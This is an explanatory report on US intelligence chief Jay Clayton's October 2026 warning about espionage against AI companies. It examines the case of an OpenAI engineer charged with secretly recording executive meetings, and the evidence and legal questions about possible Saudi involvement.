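# Jay Clayton's October 2026 warning about foreign espionage and AI

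## Who is Jay Clayton, and what counts as espionage against an AI company?

Jay Clayton is the US Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US intelligence agencies and advises the president on intelligence. Since October 2026 he has also led the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. On 16 October 2026 he told the business channel CNBC that companies and the government "need to be wary" of commercial and state-sponsored espionage, and that the United States must stay ahead of its adversaries in AI. How much weight his warning deserves depends partly on what he is in a position to know and partly on what a spy could take from an AI company.

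The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", a term researchers usually reserve for systems that surpass humans. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026) described Trump's attempt to rebrand the technology. The new name also appears in job titles, such as the acting "chief super intelligence officer" at the health department listed in GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*.

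### From Wall Street to the intelligence agencies

Clayton made his career as a corporate lawyer at the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, from May 2017 to December 2020, during Trump's first term. He then chaired the board of Apollo Global Management, a large investment firm, and returned to government in 2025 as US attorney for the Southern District of New York, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. His office there handled terrorism and drug-cartel cases, including the case against Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, according to *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), an announcement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which he now runs.

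The law requires a nominee for DNI, unlike nominees for other cabinet posts, to have "extensive national security expertise" (PBS News, *What to know about Jay Clayton*). Clayton argued that he met this requirement in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his hearing, and much of his case concerned China. As SEC chairman, he helped prepare a July 2020 government report on the risks that Chinese companies pose to US investors. He also backed a law against foreign companies that keep US inspectors away from their audits. This work concerned financial markets and had little to do with stolen secrets. The only counterespionage work he cited was from his time as a prosecutor, and he conceded that "I have not directly managed intelligence activities".

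Trump announced Clayton's nomination on 11 June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026). Lawmakers of both parties had already objected to the president's choice of acting director, Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official with no intelligence experience. Washington Examiner's *Senate punts Clayton hearing after Trump upends FISA offramp* (2026) reported that Trump told Clayton not to attend his first hearing, and the committee had to postpone it. Clayton testified on 15 July. The committee approved him by nine votes to eight along party lines, The Record reported, and the full Senate confirmed him in the last week of July.

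Clayton took the oath as the ninth DNI on 3 August. His office was smaller than in the spring because Pulte had carried out four rounds of layoffs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jay Clayton to take over as DNI on Monday*. On 4 October, Trump also gave him the AI task force.

### What a DNI controls, and why the AI job is unusual

The DNI heads a community of 18 agencies, sets their priorities, oversees the main intelligence budget and serves as the president's principal adviser on intelligence, but does not run the agencies' operations. Clayton described the limits of the role in his written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The president decides on covert action and the CIA carries it out, but the DNI has no operational control over it. The Pentagon manages a separate budget for military intelligence. When a spy breaks US law, the attorney general and the FBI investigate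 and prosecute.

He is partly responsible for countering foreign spies, though. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center sits under the DNI, and its director leads the government's counterintelligence work and sets its strategy. The center's mission also includes outreach and public warnings about intelligence threats, according to *Additional Questions for George Wesley Street* (2025), the Senate Intelligence Committee's questionnaire for the nominee to run the center. Warning companies about spies is therefore an ordinary thing for a DNI to do, but he can't order a company to tighten its security or prosecute anyone who gets past it.

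At his July hearing, Clayton said that his office's role was "principally outside of the United States" (CyberScoop, *Dems press DNI nominee Jay Clayton on election security questions*, 2026). Less than three months later, his AI portfolio put him in charge of "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions", according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Earlier in the year, people with quite different jobs had influenced AI policy. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among them. He was not directly in charge of AI testing, but Amazon's safety concerns about the AI company Anthropic went to him.

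The advantage of giving both jobs to one person is that whoever reads the intelligence on foreign spying can take it straight to the companies that need it. Clayton had promised senators "vigorous data sharing" with the private sector on cyber threats. But in the same written answers, he defended a separation between intelligence analysts, who give their assessment, and policy makers, who then "decide what to do with the information". Holding both jobs weakens that separation, because on AI he now leads the analysts and also makes policy. If the agencies concluded that something his task force had done made theft from AI companies easier, Clayton would be the official responsible for telling the president.

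Even so, three days after the CNBC interview, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton's early reviews in Washington were mostly positive.

### What Clayton told the Senate in July 2026

Democratic senators spent much of the July hearing pressing Clayton on the 2020 election, and the session gave little attention to threats from Russia and China, according to The Record's *Trump's DNI pick grilled about election security, voter fraud* (2026). Still, some of his testimony resembled the October warning. "National security and economic security are synonymous," he told the committee, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026). He said adversaries look for both economic and military ways to harm Americans, and he named Russia, China and Iran as the main adversaries. He called AI "a game changer"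 that was both an opportunity and a threat. He also cited attempts to divert restricted computer chips to China as an example of how commercial and security interests overlap.

Clayton also mentioned China in his prepared opening remarks, *Statement of Jay Clayton* (2026), where he listed "Chinese influence and exploitation of our markets" among the security problems he had confronted at the SEC.

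In a written follow-up, Senator Michael Bennet reminded Clayton of his testimony about keeping adversaries from benefiting from US AI technology. He asked Clayton to support a bill on sharing intelligence about how adversaries try to use advanced models. In his reply, published in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (Walter is his first name), Clayton did not endorse the bill, but he committed to working with the committee so that adversaries "cannot use advanced AI models" and other new technologies to undermine US security.

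However, Clayton did not mention spying on AI companies in his written answers. When the committee asked about AI before the hearing, he discussed it as a tool for intelligence analysts, good at sorting through large volumes of information but prone to bias and hallucinations (made-up statements presented as fact). His answers about protecting companies dealt with cyberattacks on their networks. After the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, asked whether it was plausible that China and other adversaries were campaigning against the construction of AI data centers in the United States. Clayton said he did not know whether the agencies had any reporting on it.

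The link between economic and national security, the concern about China and the idea of AI as a threat therefore all predate October. Warning companies directly about spies was a new emphasis for Clayton, though hardly for Washington. In March 2026 the intelligence agencies made AI a major theme of their annual threat report (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026). Defense One (2026) also reported that in July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies should devote more resources to protecting American AI companies from foreign espionage. The former officials expected China to use a range of intelligence-gathering techniques to steal AI technology for both military and economic ends.

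### State-sponsored, commercial and economic espionage

The terms for spying on companies sound interchangeable, and people often use them that way. They differ mainly in who benefits.

State-sponsored espionage is the secret gathering of information by or for a government. For example, a foreign intelligence officer might recruit an employee of a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) to find out which US agencies use the lab's models. The information need not be a trade secret or have any monetary value.

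Commercial espionage is the secret gathering of a company's information for a business rival, with or without a government's involvement. For example, a start-up might pay a competitor's engineer for the design of an unreleased product.

Economic espionage is a crime under US law. It means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. A former CIA officer told the Senate Judiciary Committee about a Google engineer who stole advanced AI secrets for China and went on to build a company with the technology, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'*. The engineer also stood to profit through his own business, so the case involved both espionage for a government and theft for private gain.

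To prove economic espionage, a prosecutor has to show that the thief copied the file and knew or intended that this would benefit a foreign government. Investigators may find no evidence of that knowledge or intent in the copied file, because copying looks the same whoever ends up with it.

The United States also limits its own spying. An executive order of October 2022 bars US agencies from intercepting communications to collect foreign trade secrets for the competitive advantage of American companies, and allows them to collect such secrets only to protect national security. Senator Ron Wyden asked Clayton whether he agreed and whether the limit should cover other kinds of spying. Clayton told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he supported the principle of focusing collection on national security. He may find the limit harder to follow because he considers economic and national security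 synonymous, and his job now includes keeping American AI in the lead.

### What a frontier lab has to lose

A spy inside a frontier lab would have a choice of targets, and they are useful for quite different things.

| What the lab holds | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers a model learns in training | Run the finished model elsewhere, without paying to train it |
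| Source code: the programs that train and operate the model | Rebuild parts of the lab's system, or search it for security holes |
| Training methods: the choice of data and settings, and the record of what failed | Train a comparable model with fewer expensive dead ends |
| Business plans: release dates, prices, pending deals | Launch first, undercut a price or outbid the lab for a contract |
| Customer data: questions, uploaded documents, account details | Read the customers' own secrets, or pick out people to deceive or blackmail |

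Model weights are the most complete thing a spy can steal from an AI company. A language model consists of a mathematical structure and an enormous list of numbers, the weights, that determine what the structure does with the text it receives. Training, the expensive part, starts with useless weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output improves. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model with suitable software and enough chips. Copying leaves the original files in place, so the lab may not notice the theft.

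The lab can do little about the copy after the theft. It can't switch the copy off or see what people ask it, and any filters that run on the lab's own servers no longer apply. The thief can also train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. However, the largest models need many specialized chips to run, so a government with stolen weights but few chips can make only limited use of the model. The chip controls that Clayton mentioned in July therefore matter for theft as well.

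Training methods are harder to guard than model weights in one respect. Weights fill very large files, so a security team can watch for large transfers. The insight that made a new model work may take only a few minutes to explain, and someone who overhears it can remember it without copying any files. Methods may also stay useful for longer. The lab will probably surpass a stolen model with its next release, while a good method can help the thief build several models.

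A developer can also obtain some of a model's abilities without taking anything from the lab's computers, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, and an outsider can do the same with only a customer account.

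A distilled model is an imitation, usually weaker than the original and best at the kinds of question its developer thought to ask. It can still save a great deal of research. At a House hearing in June 2025, a speaker said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distilled American models (U.S. Congress, 2025).

Whether distillation counts as espionage is debatable. A customer who keeps the answers from a service the lab sells has not broken into anything. But if a rival opens accounts under false names to collect answers the lab would have refused to sell it, that is much closer to espionage, even though no secret file leaves the lab.

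## What did Clayton say on CNBC?

Clayton appeared on *Squawk Box*, CNBC's morning program, on Friday 16 October 2026, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force had held its first official meeting the day before. Earlier that week, federal prosecutors had announced a charge against an OpenAI engineer they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Clayton had been a CNBC contributor from February 2021 to November 2024, according to the questionnaire he completed for the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026).

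This account of the interview relies on press reports. Reporters quoted Clayton in short phrases and paraphrased the rest, so his exact wording is uncertain on several points, some of them important.

### The espionage warning

The interviewer asked about espionage and AI companies. Clayton replied that commercial and state-sponsored espionage are both "realities", and that companies and "we as a government" "need to be wary". He was referring to espionage, though "need to be wary" could easily pass for a general warning about AI if quoted alone.

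Calling espionage a reality means only that it happens, so a single proven case of each kind would make the claim true. The Google engineer's theft for China arguably counts as both. In the reported remarks, Clayton doesn't say how often such thefts happen, who is behind them or whether they are becoming more common, all of which a company would want to know.

Clayton named both kinds of espionage and so avoided saying which kind he thought the OpenAI case was. But he told CNBC that the case pointed to efforts to overtake or keep pace with US leadership in AI, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026). If that paraphrase is accurate, he probably had a foreign beneficiary in mind, because an American rival that stole OpenAI's plans would gain on OpenAI without reducing the country's lead. EconoTimes added that prosecutors had filed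 no espionage charge, so Clayton's interpretation went further than the case against the engineer. The article did not quote his remarks about US leadership, so it is hard to tell how firmly he connected the case to international competition.

A reporter also changed his phrase "we as a government" to "the Trump administration", which is narrower. An administration is a president and the officials who serve under him, while the government also includes Congress and the courts, which interest spies too. Clayton's "we" also includes his own agencies among those that need to be wary. EconoTimes wrote that he urged companies and agencies to "remain vigilant", which suggests, unlike "need to be wary", that they are vigilant already.

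In the reported remarks, Clayton did not explain what a wary company should do. Two days before the interview, researchers drew a more specific lesson from the same case, telling DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorized access steals or leaks information. Security teams can act on this advice by, for example, limiting who can enter a meeting room or open a particular file. The advice applies whether the thief works for a government, for a competitor or alone.

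### AI in the hands of adversaries

After discussing spying on AI companies, Clayton said that people can use AI for "very good purposes" and "nefarious purposes". The same ability often serves both. For example, a model that finds a security hole in a hospital's software can help the hospital's engineers close it or help an intruder get in.

He also said that AI "amplifies" cyber risks that already exist in digital infrastructure. EconoTimes described this as infrastructure tied to critical systems for public goods, national defense and global communications. "Amplifies" implies that the weaknesses were there before AI. Suppose a water company runs old software with a known flaw. An attacker once needed the skill to exploit the flaw and the time to find a company that had not fixed it. If AI supplies some of the skill and does the searching, more people can attempt the attack against more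 companies. Updating the software still removes the flaw.

The word does not indicate scale, however. If AI made attacks slightly more frequent, companies could perhaps manage by speeding up their ordinary security work, but a hundredfold increase would require a very different response. In his reported remarks, Clayton did not say where in this range he would put the risk.

He was more definite the following month. By 25 November he was predicting that "we’re going to see more" technology outages, according to *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then he had taken on a third job, as acting cyber director, and a breach of a system belonging to the CIA and his own office had become public. Events can roughly confirm or refute his forecast, but the outcome wouldn't settle whether AI amplifies cyberattacks, because systems also fail for reasons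 unrelated to attackers.

Clayton named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical capability. This too is a paraphrase, and it doesn't make clear whether he meant capability in AI, hacking or both. According to IANS, the main adversaries he listed for the Senate in July included all of these countries except North Korea.

The reports also do not show Clayton accusing any of the four governments of a particular operation, and a government may be able to break into an AI company without having tried. The list does not help explain the case that prompted the question, because the OpenAI engineer is a Saudi national and Saudi Arabia is not on it.

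### Two threats and one remedy

Clayton's remarks combine the threat of adversaries spying on AI companies with the threat of adversaries using AI against someone else. The two are easy to confuse because both involve AI, but they differ in most of the ways that matter to a defender.

| | AI companies as targets | AI as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary does | Takes secrets from a lab | Uses a model to spy on or attack someone else |
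| Example | An employee secretly records confidential meetings | A hacker uses a model to find flaws in a power company's software |
| What the adversary needs | A way to reach the lab's staff, offices or computers | A capable model, which may be on sale or free to download |
| Who is harmed first | The lab, and perhaps its customers | The power company and the people who depend on it |
| Who is best placed to prevent it | The lab's own security staff | The power company, and any lab that can block misuse of its models |

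Clayton had some reason to discuss the threats together, because each can make the other worse. A government that stole a model's weights could use the model for hacking, and hackers could use AI to break into a lab to steal the weights.

But either can occur without the other. A spy can hide a recorder in a conference room without using AI, and a hacker can pay for an ordinary AI account without stealing anything from the company that sells it. Evidence for one threat is therefore weak evidence for the other. Even if prosecutors proved everything they allege about the OpenAI engineer, that would not show that AI makes power grids easier to attack.

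Apart from wariness, the only remedy in Clayton's reported remarks is that the United States must stay ahead of its adversaries in AI. He offered it for both threats, but it affects them differently. Better models may help defenders find flaws first, but they also give spies something more valuable to steal. It is also unclear from the reports what he meant by "ahead". A country could have the most capable models and still be slow to use them to protect its water supply.

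### The statement of 13 October

Clayton had already commented on the OpenAI case in writing and offered much the same remedy. His statement appears in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), a press release dated 13 October. He said the "serious situation" underscored why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative" (he probably meant a priority or an imperative). He said it also showed the importance of Trump's leadership in creating the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads and which had not yet held its first official meeting. He thanked the FBI and its director, Kash Patel, and affirmed the intelligence agencies' commitment to "safeguarding America’s cutting-edge intellectual property from foreign threats".

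The more direct lesson of a hidden recorder is that the company should watch its conference rooms more closely. It isn't obvious why the recorder also shows the need to win a race. Clayton may have reasoned that people try to steal American AI because the American lead is so valuable, and that the country must therefore keep it. That view is coherent, but it doesn't explain how having the lead would stop someone from planting another recorder.

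The press release and the interview share this emphasis on leading but differ in other ways. In the press release, Clayton mentioned only foreign threats. In the interview, he gave commercial espionage equal weight, which fits the evidence better because the charge is about intercepting conversations, regardless of who would have received the recordings. The press release was also entirely about protecting American technology from theft, and he raised the idea of AI as a tool for attackers only in the interview.

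On 13 October, Clayton presented protection as something the intelligence agencies provide. Three days later, he told companies that they had to be on their guard as well. His later statement is closer to how the work is divided, since OpenAI's own staff found the device.

Two other officials who commented in the same press release marked the accusations as unproven. Patel said that the engineer "allegedly concealed" the device, and Craig Missakian, the US attorney for the Northern District of California, spoke of people who try to steal American technology, "as alleged in the complaint". Clayton used no such qualifier, but he also did not describe what the engineer had done. Patel called the protection of American AI one of the FBI's highest counterintelligence priorities, which suggests that the bureau, like Clayton, saw the case as more than an ordinary workplace crime.

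### How the press covered the interview

News outlets covered the appearance differently. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) treated it as news about the Super Intelligence Force and listed Clayton's main comments. He said the group had set out "a protocol and a path" for carrying out the White House Accord, the voluntary commitments on AI that Trump and AI company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. He also said the group was "in dialogue with the frontier labs", had formed three committees and would have Trump's adviser David Sacks lead a study of AI risks. The list does not include Clayton's warning about espionage.

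EconoTimes put cyber risks to infrastructure in its headline and opening sentence, then covered espionage in the second paragraph and the OpenAI case in the third. It reported both threats, but put AI as a tool ahead of AI companies as targets, which the interviewer had asked about.

Stan covered the interview in only a short paragraph, where Clayton called the task force's first meeting "very good". The article opened with a warning that Clayton and the task force's other leaders had sent to AI companies that week. They told the companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

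In his espionage remarks, Clayton described AI companies as potential victims. But he also told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any AI wrongdoing, according to Reuters, and his task force was demanding that the companies report their own failures promptly. These two approaches can conflict, because a lab that discovers a theft has good reason to ask the intelligence agencies for help but may hesitate if the official in charge of those agencies also leads the group judging its conduct.

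The planned risk study focuses mostly on the dangers of AI itself. Stan listed its subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (the systems a country depends on, such as power and water), biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Theft from AI companies could come up under cybersecurity, but it isn't listed as a separate subject.

None of these reports contains new intelligence, figures on thefts or attempted thefts, or the name of a foreign operation. Clayton also did not announce a rule requiring companies to protect themselves better. The task force had not discussed new laws or rules at its meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan cited. Gold also found that the group was focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

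Clayton gave too little detail for his audience to judge the warning on his evidence, so they had to trust him because of his position or look at the public cases. The agencies may still have evidence. Clayton could hardly describe a secret investigation on breakfast television, and doing so might tell the spies that someone was watching them.

The former officials who testified to the House in July had been blunter than Clayton. They said that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton's reported remarks on CNBC don't assess how well his agencies are doing.

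## Was the OpenAI recording device a case of foreign espionage?

The recordings may have been part of foreign espionage, but prosecutors have not shown that, and they had not charged espionage when a judge reviewed the case on 24 November 2026. The engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, faces one count of intercepting conversations. Prosecutors have evidence that he secretly recorded meetings at OpenAI and that he was in regular contact with people connected to the Saudi government, but they have not publicly shown that he made the recordings for anyone in Saudi Arabia. No jury has heard the case, and most of what the public knows about his conduct comes from the FBI and prosecutors.

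### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, according to the Department of Justice. He had worked at Meta before that, according to his LinkedIn profile, cited in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

According to the complaint, Alfozan began preparing around mid-August 2026. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he asked an AI assistant OpenAI provides to its staff which meeting rooms held six or more people and which hosted important meetings. He also asked where the company usually met "external partners". Staff later found the recorder in a room that fitted this description. OpenAI used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners, and only executives and their assistants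 could reserve it. Alfozan was not authorized to join meetings there.

Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife asked for help building a continuous audio recorder, encrypting its memory card and making its USB connection "power-only". Later prompts concerned a second and third unit. The FBI attributes the prompts to Alfozan, partly because the account shared identifiers with his own, and the complaint does not charge his wife. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports an allegation that Alfozan set up the recorder so that it would not appear in the television's settings. A power-only connection would explain this, because a USB device that only draws power doesn't identify itself to the television it is plugged into.

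OpenAI concluded that someone installed the recorder around 28 September. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days that month. On the 28th he was near it for more than four hours, and someone compiled the recorder's firmware (the software that runs it) the same day. But the room had no camera at the time, so no footage shows him installing anything.

Staff found the device on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the television. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. Gioino reported that OpenAI copied the card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files. The complaint therefore did not establish whether the device had recorded any conversations.

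By 5 October the room had a hidden camera, which filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Staff had found the device five days earlier, although some reports, including Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), describe the footage as showing him planting it. The footage is still stronger evidence than the earlier sightings near the room, because few people have a reason to look behind a television in a room they aren't supposed to use.

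On the same day, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff found a second recording board in it, along with his wallet and ID, and removed the board. He collected the bag the next day and reported several items stolen. The list that Gioino quoted included sunglasses and a power bank but no recording board.

The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He first appeared in court on 13 October, the day the complaint became public, and OpenAI fired him.

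### What connects him to Saudi Arabia

Much of the evidence about Saudi Arabia appeared in a memo that prosecutors filed on 18 October, two days after Clayton's CNBC interview. They wrote it to persuade a judge to keep Alfozan in jail, so it focuses on reasons he might flee.

According to the memo, Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, some as recently as 5 October, the day the camera filmed him. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wanted him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!", and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. When the royal asked when he would leave OpenAI, Alfozan said he would stay until his stock vested.

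Investigators also found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September. It listed finding an apartment, finding a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son. The family had one-way tickets for 12 October. After the arrest, his wife and infant son left earlier than planned, on business-class tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

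Other connections emerged in November. Prosecutors said Alfozan had been in contact with representatives of the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, according to Focal News. He was also a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm that lists a Saudi prince as another partner, according to *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a CNBC report. CNBC did not report any accusation against the prince.

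Alfozan's lawyers said that he bought the tickets for the trip more than two weeks before the alleged installation, and that the couple planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia after the birth of their son. Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, reported that the lawyers also cited his ties to the United States. He had lived there for 15 years, attended MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and held permanent residency since 2020. He had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November.

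The complaint says he was asking about meeting rooms in mid-August, so he could have planned both the trip and the recordings by the time he bought the plane tickets. That weakens the ticket date as evidence in his favor. A list that includes a job for his wife also sounds more like a move than a two-month visit. But someone leaving the United States for good has little use for a citizenship interview, and many people move back to their home countries without stealing anything.

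The recruitment messages are ambiguous too. They show that a powerful royal wanted Alfozan's expertise in Saudi Arabia, and they suggest why Alfozan might have wanted to bring more than his own experience. But if the royal had been running him as a spy, Alfozan would have been more useful staying at OpenAI, and the royal kept asking when he would leave. The messages quoted in press reports are about jobs and contain no request for OpenAI's information or mention of a recording.

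Headlines blurred this distinction. Deccan Chronicle's *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) could easily suggest that Saudi Arabia had backed the recording. Prosecutors wrote that the former employee had "what appears to be considerable support from a foreign government", but they offered this as a reason he might not stay for his trial.

### The dispute over bail

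At the first bail hearing, on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse sided with prosecutors. He found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Alfozan had offered almost all his assets, about $1 million, as security, but the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

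Bail works because defendants lose money if they flee, so it is no deterrent if a government will refund them. Tse asked whether the consulate's offer would still stand if bail were $10 million and said it looked "like a blank check" (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

The offer, like the tickets for Alfozan's family, came after the arrest. It shows that Saudi officials wanted to help him once he was in trouble. The help is only weak evidence of what they knew in September, because governments help their citizens abroad, though rarely with an open-ended promise of money.

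In mid-November the court set the trial for 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). Around the same time, Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, asked again for his client's release. In the motion, Rizk said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence to support the theory" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or the "speculation" that he was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia.

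Tse granted the request on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. "The government doesn't have that." Alfozan had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he would put up $500,000 of the $1 million bond himself and three longtime friends would guarantee the rest. The risk to his friends' money may deter him from fleeing more than the risk to his own, though Saudi Arabia could repay them.

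Tse's remark is the clearest judicial comment so far on the espionage question, and Tse had earlier been skeptical of Alfozan. But a judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant is likely to flee or endanger anyone, not whether he is guilty. Tse was describing the case that prosecutors had brought by then. Prosecutors objected that the defense "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", Bot Mutiny reported.

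The next day prosecutors asked a federal judge to revoke Alfozan's release, arguing that he had no more reason to stay than when Tse first detained him. A hearing was scheduled for the afternoon of 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Alfozan's lawyer said he had fully complied with his release conditions.

By then prosecutors had much stronger evidence of recording than in October. They had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including recordings of dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, Focal News reported. Some files had AI-generated transcripts, which he had sorted by date and content. Prosecutors said the evidence "strongly suggests" that he recorded many meetings he had no authority to attend and did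 not attend.

The recorder behind the television was in place for only about two days at the end of September, so it can't have produced recordings from the whole month. If prosecutors are right about the files, Alfozan must also have used another device or method, which the press reports do not explain. The transcripts suggest that he meant to use what he recorded, but they don't show whether this was for a government, a future employer or himself.

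### Interception and economic espionage compared

Prosecutors charged Alfozan under the federal Wiretap Act when they had a hidden recorder but no readable recordings. The law covers anyone who intentionally uses, or "endeavors" to use, a device to intercept a private conversation. Prosecutors can therefore win without showing that the recorder captured any speech.

Economic espionage is a separate crime, under a law of 1996, and requires different proof.

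| | Interception of oral communications | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| What the person did | Used, or tried to use, a device to capture a private conversation | Took, copied or kept a trade secret without permission, or tried to |
| What the information must be | Anything said in private, however trivial | A secret that is valuable because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect |
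| State of mind | Meant to capture the conversation | Meant to benefit a foreign government or its agents, or knew that the theft would |
| Longest prison term | 5 years | 15 years |

To prove interception, prosecutors must show that Alfozan placed or used a recorder, that he did so intentionally, and that the speakers reasonably expected privacy. The last point should be easy to prove for a conference room reserved for executives. Federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, so it matters whether Alfozan attended the meetings on his computer. His motive hardly matters, since he could be guilty even if he had recorded the executives out of curiosity about the value of his stock.

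His purpose would be central to an economic espionage charge. Prosecutors would have to identify a particular trade secret in the recordings. So far they have said only that many of the files involve "discussions of what may be trade secrets". They would also have to prove that he took the secret knowingly and without permission, and that he meant the theft to benefit the Saudi government or knew that it would. As of the October detention hearing, they had not said what he wanted the recordings for, according to Ortutay and Marcelo.

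Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked him to do it. The law also counts organizations that a foreign government controls, so an engineer who steals a secret to use in his next job at a state-controlled AI company could be guilty even if his new employer knows nothing about it. This is probably the most plausible way the recruitment messages could lead to an espionage charge. Prosecutors also would not have to prove that he handed anything over, because copying a secret with the required intent, or attempting to, is enough.

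In late October, investigators were assessing whether Alfozan had planned to share information with Saudi officials, which could lead to an economic espionage charge. They had not filed one, and there was no report of a completed transfer, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). A month later, when Tse granted bail, the case was still limited to interception. Prosecutors had warned in their October memo that Alfozan could face "additional serious charges", and they may add some before the trial.

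They also have options between the two. Theft of trade secrets, under the same 1996 law, requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner, which can include the thief. Another law makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. That charge doesn't require a trade secret, but it requires that the foreign government direct or control the person, and the public evidence against Alfozan is weakest on that point.

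Prosecutors in the same district have used the agent law before. Wu (2019), an FBI special agent, wrote an affidavit supporting charges that two former Twitter employees and a third man had acted for Saudi Arabia. That complaint included the accusation of working for a foreign government from the start, while the complaint against Alfozan contains no such accusation.

### What OpenAI may have lost

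After the arrest, OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This is only partly reassuring, because a conference-room recorder would be a poor way to get weights or source code.

But OpenAI's list omits training methods and business plans, which are what executives talk about in meetings. According to the complaint, conversations in that room often covered unreleased research, product plans and OpenAI's dealings with governments. OpenAI also made the statement in October, before prosecutors described the dozens of September recordings. It is therefore quite possible that the statement is accurate and OpenAI still lost valuable secrets.

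The damage may be small if the recordings never left Alfozan's computer. The FBI has the files and can work out what OpenAI's executives said, but it will be harder to find out whether anyone else obtained the recordings.

### How well the case fits Clayton's warning

If the allegations are true, the case is a good example of an insider threat and supports Clayton's advice to be wary, whoever the recordings were for. Alfozan didn't need to break into the building, and he used the company's own AI assistant to learn where important people met. The equipment was a small circuit board on which almost anyone could store audio.

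The case is much weaker support for a warning about state-sponsored espionage. The public evidence shows contact with Saudi officials, but not that they requested or received anything. Clayton told CNBC that the case pointed to efforts to catch up with American AI. He may have known more than the public did, since the intelligence agencies could have seen the Saudi messages before prosecutors described them. But five weeks after his remark, prosecutors still had not persuaded Tse that the case involved espionage.

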